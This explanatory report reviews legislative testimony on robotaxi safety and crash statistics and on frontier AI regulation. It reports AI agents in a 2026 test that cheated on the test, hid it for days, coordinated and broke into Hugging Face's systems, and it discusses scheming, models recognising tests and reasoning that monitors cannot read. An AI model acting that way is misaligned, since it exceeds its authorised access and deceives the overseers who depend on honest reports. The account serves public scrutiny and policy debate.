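Waymo had a harder time explaining why its cars passed stopped school buses. When a bus stops and puts out its stop sign, other traffic has to wait so that children can cross. People had reportedly documented more than 20 Waymo cars passing stopped buses in Austin and 6 in Atlanta, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Peña answered that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and that the company was collecting data on different lighting patterns to improve its software. He did not mention that cameras had recorded the cars passing buses even after an update meant to fix the problem, according to the news report *Senators grill Waymo and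 Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*.

Neither side gave a failure rate or a comparable figure for human drivers. The Austin and Atlanta counts omit the total number of encounters, and Peña cited thousands of encounters without saying how many were failures. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash, so Waymo's low crash rates could be accurate and still not reflect this fault. The failed update is stronger evidence because it concerns how well the company corrects a known danger.

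Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed Peña on the remote staff who advise the cars. Peña said some of them work in the Philippines, but he could not say how many. Markey considered this a safety problem. He had already written to Waymo and several competitors on February 3, and Representative Buddy Carter later asked the Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety and national security, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

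Markey learned more from the companies' written replies than from the hearing. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, said that the truck company's remote specialists all work in Texas and Pennsylvania. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that its staff all work in Michigan. Waymo said in its February 17 reply that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. Waymo's agents respond to requests for help from the car, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the software can reject the advice. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. Waymo said that only its American staff deal with collisions and the police. They also have a tool for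 moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but nobody had used it outside training.

If the software drives as Waymo described, an extra tenth of a second matters little, and an agent's location matters less than senators suggested. The number of agents may matter more. Markey asked how often the cars request help. Waymo said it keeps detailed figures but did not provide them. It argued that the raw number is "not material" because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. Aurora gave no figure either, and May Mobility said such numbers could mislead. Yet in San Francisco in December, Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could handle. The request rate would help outsiders judge how close the staff normally are to being overloaded.

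### The company as the driver

Smith made seven points in his opening statement to the senators:

1. American driving is dangerous.
2. Arrogance about automation is careless.
3. The best available sign that an automated vehicle is safe is the trustworthiness of the company behind it.
4. Safety is "a marriage, not a wedding", so oversight has to last as long as the vehicle is on the road.
5. People will place many of their hopes and fears about AI in general on these cars.
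6. Local governments have essential expertise, and they already subsidise the industry when firefighters move stuck cars or wake sleeping passengers.
7. Congress should not take power away from states and communities.

The third point rests on the legal idea that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are their drivers. For that reason, he said, "There are no 'self-driving' or 'driverless' cars." In his written answers of February 27, he explained that a company drives through its software and its remote staff together, so it could not escape blame by shifting it between the two, and a city could ticket it for a moving violation as it would any driver.

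Regulators have to decide about a system before it has driven the millions of miles on real roads needed to establish directly how safe it is. Smith would therefore have them judge the company's trustworthiness: whether it explains what it is doing, supports its claims with data that others can verify, and reports its failures. He gave two examples of companies that he called "at best, sloppy" with such data. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise showed regulators a video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian, but it neither showed nor mentioned that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later paid a criminal fine. The second example was Tesla. In 2019 a driver relying on its driver assistance ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, and acknowledged having them only after an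 independent expert recovered them from the car. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages.

Smith wrote that the victims could sue Tesla only because they were not its customers, whose contracts require private arbitration. He and Brooks objected to arbitration clauses, which keep disputes away from juries and can hide a pattern of failures from the public. Smith added that people who cannot drive are the least free to refuse a robotaxi company's terms.

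Both examples also show the difficulty with his test. The missing evidence came to light after people had been hurt, and in the Tesla case an outside expert had to find it. A regulator that relies on trust needs its own way to catch a company that conceals something. Even an honest account of one company's failure does not ensure that others learn from it. After the Cruise crash, Smith assumed that every company would redesign its cars to detect someone underneath. Waymo cars have since killed a cat and a dog, in circumstances that he said "suggest I was wrong".

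He defended state power out of the same concern, since state juries can push manufacturers to keep up when federal standards fall behind. He was puzzled that others at the hearing had connected preemption with competition from China. He wrote that Congress cannot override Chinese law, which requires a company to negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver.

### Thin regulators and neglected remedies

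Cummings wanted NHTSA to lead but doubted it could. She told senators the government had not kept enough people who understood complex systems such as self-driving cars, let alone people who could manage them. Ten years later, Smith compared NHTSA's total staff to that of a single Amazon warehouse and said the workers in one McDonald's would easily outnumber its automated driving team, though he gave no headcount. He called the Trump administration's cuts to that team devastating for its expertise and morale.

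Brooks also said that NHTSA could revoke its crash-reporting order at any time, and that the order lets manufacturers black out large parts of what they submit. He supported a bill that would write the reporting into law and extend it to incidents short of a crash. He also wanted federal automation rules to cover level two driver assistance. He said level two cars have been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than cars at all the higher levels combined. A law starting at level three would therefore miss most of the harm so far. The comparison doesn't show that level two cars are more dangerous per mile, because there are far more of them on the road.

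More broadly, Brooks complained that carmakers promote automation while resisting technology that could save lives sooner. He said they had pushed to delay rules on automatic emergency braking and opposed systems that prevent speeding or detect drunk drivers. By his figures, speed is a factor in almost a third of crashes and impairment in a third of fatal ones. Cantwell (2026), the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement* that automatic emergency braking reduces injuries from rear collisions by 60 percent. Smith wrote that European roads are safer partly because new vehicles there must meet requirements that don't apply to American ones. He told senators that, as a South Carolinian, he was ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in Britain.

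These comparisons counter the industry's claim that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths, because a rule on braking or speeding would eventually apply to every new car, while Waymo has only a few thousand vehicles. They are not a reason to oppose automated cars, since Congress could require better brakes and allow robotaxis in the same bill, and a robotaxi safer than the human drivers it competes with would still prevent injuries.

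### How much proof, and when

The academics disagreed most about timing. Cummings opposed any certification until companies had disclosed how they test, and supported California's rule that a human must sit in the driver's seat in the meantime. Kalra thought proof of safety might be impossible to get in advance. Test fleets would need decades or longer to drive enough miles to compare their deaths and injuries with those of human drivers, and a road test of basic skills would prove little. Existing standards for car electronics assume that a driver can correct the machine's errors. The software also improves with experience on real roads, so a law that required near perfection before deployment could prevent the cars from ever reaching it.

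Kalra compared the cars to teenage drivers, who are a danger to others while they gain the experience that makes them safer. Society reduces that danger with age limits and learner's permits. She proposed that regulators could similarly accept a lower standard of safety for small trials at low speed, in good weather and on simple routes, and demand a higher one before wide use. Drug trials work like this, with more evidence required as more patients take the medicine. She thought it sensible to allow the cars once they were safer than the average human driver, and saw an argument for allowing them earlier if that made them improve faster. But she acknowledged that Americans had reached no consensus on the threshold. She also told the subcommittee that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a company working on automated vehicles.

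Kalra's main historical example was the airbag (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). In 1977 NHTSA predicted that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year. It later calculated that they had saved 8,369 over the 14 years to 2001. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many cars in those years had no airbags, but even the later figure of 2,000 to 3,000 lives a year was far below the prediction. The agency also attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to airbags. Early models inflated with enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt, which endangered children, small women and the elderly. Yet manufacturers had reasonably mature airbags by the early 1970s, and Kalra estimated that leaving them out of most cars might have led to thousands of deaths. Her example shows that safety forecasts can be badly wrong, but also that delaying a safety technology can lead to deaths.

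Smith accepted that companies will deploy cars before anyone can fully prove them safe. He emphasized what happens afterwards: a safety case that the company keeps updating and outsiders can challenge, public explanations of failures, and liability to the people it injures. Brooks also wanted mandatory standards and independent review, and described crash victims as casualties of an experiment "for which they did not volunteer". Cummings and Ryan had raised the same moral problem in 2014. They objected to accepting some deaths on the grounds that the total will fall, because nobody had yet proved it would and many people think a company has duties to each person it puts at risk. Kalra's gradual approach reduces that risk, but early passengers and bystanders would still bear it for the benefit of those who come later.

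Kalra expected safety to become easy to demonstrate once the cars were in wide use. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, so the dispute over its cars is increasingly about whether outsiders can check the results. A new company with a few dozen cars is still in roughly the same position as Google in 2016, with too few miles to demonstrate safety.

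## What developers, researchers and critics have told legislators about frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI have told legislators that its benefits are vast, its risks are real but manageable, and rules should not slow the country down. Independent researchers and former employees say AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and companies cannot check themselves. Critics of both groups say talk of future benefits or future catastrophe hides the harm AI does now and serves the industry.

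### Altman's support for licensing in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for regulation on May 16, 2023, about six months after his company released ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records him saying that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain capability level. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he also proposed creating a US or global agency.

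A licence would let the government stop a company from releasing a model. Altman accepted this mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, but he did not explain how. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, had quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and had asked Altman about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out that he had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". He was more specific about elections, where he worried that models could persuade voters one at a time.

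Altman also defended GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, which he said the company had spent over six months testing with help from outside experts. He said it was more likely than any comparable, widely used model to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests. This comparison doesn't include a failure rate, and even the best model available could still fail often. He said the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks". He welcomed Blumenthal's suggestion that independent laboratories publish scorecards on each model's accuracy.

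Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risks to people. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses and tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine. Altman's proposal would require the maker of a very capable model to get permission however its customers used it, while IBM's would place few rules on the same model until someone put it to a risky use. The difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test that involved no customers.

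### Altman's position in 2025

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. The panel included no independent researcher or critic. Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

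He gave competition as his reason. He said that the best AI systems need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that restricts any of these cannot make the best models. People elsewhere would then choose another country's products, and America would lose the influence it gains from the world using its technology. He was also nervous about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out the right ones. Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

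Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a "notable shift in posture". It was a reversal on approval before release, because a licence is a form of prior approval. Altman's view of regulation in general had changed less. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules should depend on risk. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". Schatz also said he didn't think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing the European-style approval that Cruz had asked the witnesses about.

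Altman illustrated his answer to Schatz with air travel, saying passengers want to trust a plane without testing it themselves. The example supports prior approval better than it supports his own position, because the FAA certifies airliners before they carry passengers.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) predicted that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude" but gave no estimate of either. His forecasts of capability are easier to check. He expected tools for sophisticated software engineering in 2025, possible scientific breakthroughs from AI-designed experiments in 2026, and useful robots in 2027. The first forecast has come true even by the account of a critic, Kokotajlo, who testified in 2026 that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies. But a more capable model can do more good and more harm, so an accurate forecast of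 capability does not show which will be greater.

Other developers have combined large promises with warnings. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) told senators in December 2023 that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within a decade. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

The companies' public position had changed again by September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), but its statement did not say whether it would again accept licensing. Altman declined to testify at a hearing on the attack, and the company said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. The day before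 the hearing, AI executives met President Trump and signed a safety commitment that he called "morally binding". In it, they described controls and audits that companies should adopt and said each company was responsible for developing its own technology safely. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, complained that the companies wanted an antitrust exemption and wanted "to write all the regulations", LaCasse reported.

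### Warnings from researchers and former employees

On July 25, 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified to the same Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman. Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI to take many decades, but now thought it could arrive within a few years to two decades. Russell asked for a mandatory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and for a power to recall systems that break the rules. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), a later submission based partly on this testimony, he described himself as an AI researcher of over 40 years who wanted AI to spread the benefits of civilisation.

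Blumenthal called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based" and told them he had concluded that Congress needed a regulatory agency, according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. He wanted the agency to react to problems and also to invest in countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. But the scientists' case depended largely on expert judgement about systems that did not yet exist.

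Former employees could testify about what companies were already doing. At the subcommittee's hearing on September 17, 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, said that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the public did not realise how seriously AI companies took the goal of building human-level AI. A claim about weak security is more useful to legislators than a general warning because an inspector with access to the company could test it.

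Researchers also speak to senators in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes plans for a session on September 16, 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Such a briefing may persuade senators, but without a public transcript, other experts cannot respond to what the speakers said.

### The Hugging Face incident and the "Rogue AI" hearing

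Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on September 30, 2026, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the incident. He testified that policymakers needed reliable information "about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

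In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the Hugging Face attack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort.

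The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and it then cancelled the credentials, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2026). Senators were more concerned about the agents' concealment and about how little they themselves knew of other incidents. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said companies might never report many of them.

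Even Painter's account depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated for six days and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. No law required OpenAI to give them access or disclose so much detail. Kokotajlo objected that METR could examine only one of several incidents, which he compared to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

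Senators from both parties had already sent OpenAI separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Hawley sent 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He held his hearing the day before the deadline.

Painter mainly supplied the facts. The other four witnesses offered different remedies, which LaCasse, Liu and Kokotajlo describe.

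| Witness | Main proposals to Congress |
|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI) | Give qualified outside researchers the same access as employees throughout development; require monitoring; keep models' reasoning readable |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Make companies disclose incident logs and how they use their computing power; spend less of that power on automating AI research |
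| Paul Ohm (Georgetown University) | Make AI companies strictly liable for serious physical harm; let victims of AI cyberattacks sue under federal hacking law |
| Kurt Gaudette (Dragos, which protects industrial systems) | Modernise the sharing of information about cyberattacks; give utilities a clear federal contact during an attack |

Hobbhahn's main worry was "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. He called the recent incidents "warning shots". *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites a test to show how fast capability was growing. Anthropic's model Claude had to speed up the code for training a small AI model, and made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This is strong evidence of progress on that task, but no agreed scale measures control in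 the same way. The claim that capability is outrunning control therefore compares a measurement of capability with a judgement about control. Apollo does the kind of evaluation that Hobbhahn wants Congress to require, and would probably gain work from such a law.

Kokotajlo doubted that inspection would be enough. He expected people at AI companies to become like a board of directors for a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was happening. He therefore wanted the government to slow the automation of AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10 percent. The rest could go to safety research and to serving customers, which would also lower prices. He argued that outsiders could check compliance because progress towards automated research would visibly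 slow.

Ohm was more concerned with who pays for harm. Prosecutors in hacking cases must usually prove intent, a test legislators wrote for human beings. Under strict liability, a company would owe compensation even if no one could show it had been careless. Hawley favoured a version that would punish reckless design, and announced a bill before the hearing. Both approaches give companies a reason to be careful, but they take effect after the harm, and the amount a company can pay is limited by what it has.

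Gaudette described a more familiar danger, human attackers using AI. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than creating new ways to attack industrial equipment. In his example, someone used AI to try to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Help with monitoring would be useful to them whatever Congress decides about rogue agents.

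### The dispute over China

Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". The executives on the panel agreed the United States was ahead, at least in their own areas, but not by much. Altman put the lead at "not a huge amount of time". Brad Smith of Microsoft said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China. He also acknowledged that other countries would use American AI only if they trusted it, which makes competition a reason for safety rules as well as for speed.

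At the "Rogue AI" hearing, senators argued about whether stricter safeguards would give China the lead. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, supported some safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not set similar limits. At the February hearing on self-driving cars, Peters had cited competition with China as a reason to pass a law.

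Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the assumption behind these warnings. He asked whether China, which had "severely restricted the internet and social media", would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society. If he is right, China has its own reason to control agents. But the Chinese government could restrict agents at home and still push its companies to build more capable models, so Gallego answered only part of Ernst's concern.

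Ernst's objection also applied to only some of the proposals. Outside evaluators, incident logs and liability would add costs without pausing development. Kokotajlo's limit on computing power for AI research would deliberately slow American companies, but LaCasse reported that he argued it could slow China's progress too. If he is right, the United States would give up less of its lead than Peters feared. The disagreement is partly about how much Chinese developers depend on American advances, and the senators did not settle that question.

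### Critics who emphasise present harms

In 2023 Marcus told senators what chatbots had already done. One had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Another seemed to have contributed to a person's decision to take their own life. A third had advised someone posing as a 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He blamed "corporate irresponsibility", widespread use, weak regulation and unreliable technology. He summarised the big companies' plan as "trust us" and noted that OpenAI, which had promised to work without financial pressure, now depended largely on Microsoft.

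Like the researchers, Marcus wanted independent scientists to test models before release, in something like a clinical trial. But he differed from them on timing, and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, might be 50 years away. Two years later, Altman predicted that it would arrive before the end of Trump's term. Legislators who believed Marcus would deal with fraud and bad medical advice first, but they would have little time to prepare for AGI if Altman was right.

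Both views were represented at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on December 6, 2023, where participants submitted written statements outside the normal hearing process. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) came from Data & Society, an institute that studies AI's effects on society. ITIF, a think tank, compared fear of AI in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It argued that stopping physics research for that reason would have been a mistake. The comparison is a fair warning against alarming stories, but physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI researchers have no such natural experiment. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the comparison,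 because AI agents have now done a small version of what researchers feared.

Some critics say the industry supports rules out of self-interest. A licence costs a large company little and may keep smaller rivals out, and warnings about extraordinary power can also serve as advertising. Altman's record only partly fits this explanation. If he had wanted licensing mainly to block competitors, he would have had little reason to call prior approval disastrous two years later.

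Economic harm has become another theme. On June 11, 2026, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Senate Banking Committee that the AI industry endangers the economy and the public whether or not there is a financial bubble, according to AI Now (2026). Legislators often bring up present harms themselves. At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised fraud and children's safety, as Bernie Moreno did with Altman in 2025.

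The researchers and the critics agree more about remedies than about dangers. On September 16, 2026, groups that work on catastrophic risk joined consumer and civic groups such as Common Sense Media and Public Citizen in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They cited products that endanger users and the summer's AI incidents.

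In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard the same dispute during its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its report of February 2, 2024 mostly supported the critics' priorities. The peers thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and the government was focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety. They wanted more attention to cyberattacks, disinformation and other near-term dangers, and warned that large companies might gain too much influence over the rules. They considered a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and noted that there were no agreed warning signs for a sudden, uncontrolled rise in capability. In 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into the regulation of AI.

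### Evidence in place of crash rates

**Evaluation results** come from giving a model set tasks and scoring what it does. Success at a task shows that the model has at least that ability. A good safety score is harder to interpret because it covers only the situations that the testers chose. Kokotajlo said that the agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack had apparently received alignment training, which aims to make a model pursue its developers' goals, and had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations". Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently outside tests.

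Evaluators have tried to address this by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far away models were from reasoning in a form people could not understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully follow, and had no reliable solution. Training a second model to translate seemed "very brittle" to him. If he is right, evaluators are losing one of their best ways to tell when a score is misleading.

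Incident reports show that a failure is possible but rarely how common it is. The Hugging Face case is unusual because the total number of agents is known. About 700 of 10,000, or 7 percent, took part. This figure cannot be used like a crash rate to predict what the next 10,000 agents would do. The agents communicated with one another, so their decisions were not independent, and all of them came from one test by one company. Calculating a rate for the industry would require every company to report its failures, and OpenAI's silence about the German website shows why voluntary reports would not be enough. Disclosing incident logs, as Kokotajlo proposed, could supply those reports, but companies would also have to say how much they ran their agents.

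Forecasts can warn legislators about systems that do not exist yet, and some have been accurate. Meserole (2026), who leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a House subcommittee that an earlier forecast of AI capabilities had turned out largely right. The testimony cites a forecasting paper that Hobbhahn co-wrote, so the industry and one of its prominent critics draw on some of the same work. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president on the same panel.

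Even a good forecast of what models can do does not predict how much harm they will cause. Forecasts can also be too broad to check. In 2016 OpenAI's Greg Brockman told senators that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman cited this in 2025 to show how much faster progress had been than expected, but his own prediction of AGI by January 2029 mostly falls within Brockman's range. Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 has a clear date, but neither outcome would prove it wrong. To judge his accuracy, legislators would need to compare many of his forecasts with what happened.

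Kokotajlo told senators that he **resigned** from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. His resignation suggests that he was sincere, and his work there gave him knowledge that outsiders lacked, but neither shows that his judgement was correct. Employees who think their company is careful usually stay, and they rarely testify, so a panel of former employees is not a fair sample of opinion inside the company. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left in 2024, two years before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

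As more recent evidence, he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had published a statement on AI risk. Selsam wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. This is one person's account, but it describes current work at OpenAI, and an auditor could measure practices such as how much AI-written code a human reads before the company uses it.

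## What crash statistics can and cannot show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven far enough to show that its cars have many fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. It had not shown the same for deaths, and no other company publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to check either claim about its own cars.

### How to compare crash rates

A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has to count the same thing for both. Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, when police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so for every million miles there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right human benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous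 as they are.

Chance also affects the count, and a fleet may have few crashes in a year through luck, particularly if it has driven only a short distance. Researchers therefore give a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. After 100 crashes, the range extends about 20 percent either side of the observed rate, but after four it runs from about a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times it. Precision depends on the number of crashes, so measuring the rate of a rare outcome, such as death, takes many more miles than measuring that of a common one.

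### The miles needed to compare deaths

In 2016, a year before Kalra's testimony to the House, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their simplest case assumes a perfect record:

1. Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through that mile without a death is 1 − *F*.
2. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*) multiplied by itself *n* times. When *F* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*).
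3. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. To have 95 percent confidence that the real car is safer, researchers need a distance that this imaginary car would have only a 5 percent chance of completing without a death. So e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *n* = −ln(0.05) / *F*, or about 3 / *F*.
5. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles.

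A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The human rate for reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, too few even for injuries.

No real fleet is perfect, and the distance required grows quickly once researchers allow for some deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive over 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that its cars are 20 percent less deadly than human drivers. The distance required also grows as human drivers become safer. At the 1994 American rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, the perfect fleet would have needed only about 173 million miles.

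Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 death rate, human driving over that distance would lead to 2.96 deaths on average, with a 5.2 percent chance of none (e^(−2.96)). Even with no deaths, Waymo would have been about 4 million miles short of the 95 percent standard, a distance its cars now cover in about a week. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

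Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If its cars cut the death rate by 80 percent, researchers would have about an 87 percent chance of showing that they are less deadly than human drivers after 578 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months, for a total of about 270 million. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

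### Waymo's own studies

Researchers at Waymo have published two main comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. It found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmarks, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent study of federal crash reports. There were enough miles to compare injury crashes overall, but too few to compare crashes by type.

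*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on 11 types of crash, using 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving through January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer of these collisions that injured someone (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer that set off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common. None of the 11 types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

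The comparison depends heavily on how the researchers built the human benchmark. They took police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles, and excluded freeway driving. They then weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. If Waymo's cars do a fifth of their driving in a busy district, human driving in that district makes up a fifth of the benchmark. Without this weighting, a company's cars would look less safe than they are if they drove mainly in dangerous districts, and safer than they are if they drove mainly in quiet suburbs.

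Unreported crashes were a harder problem, because Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. The researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for the missing crashes. They did not adjust the human rates of airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes, because they had no good estimate of how many go unreported.

Waymo now updates the results every few months using the same methods. The table shows its rates through June 2026. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

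| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

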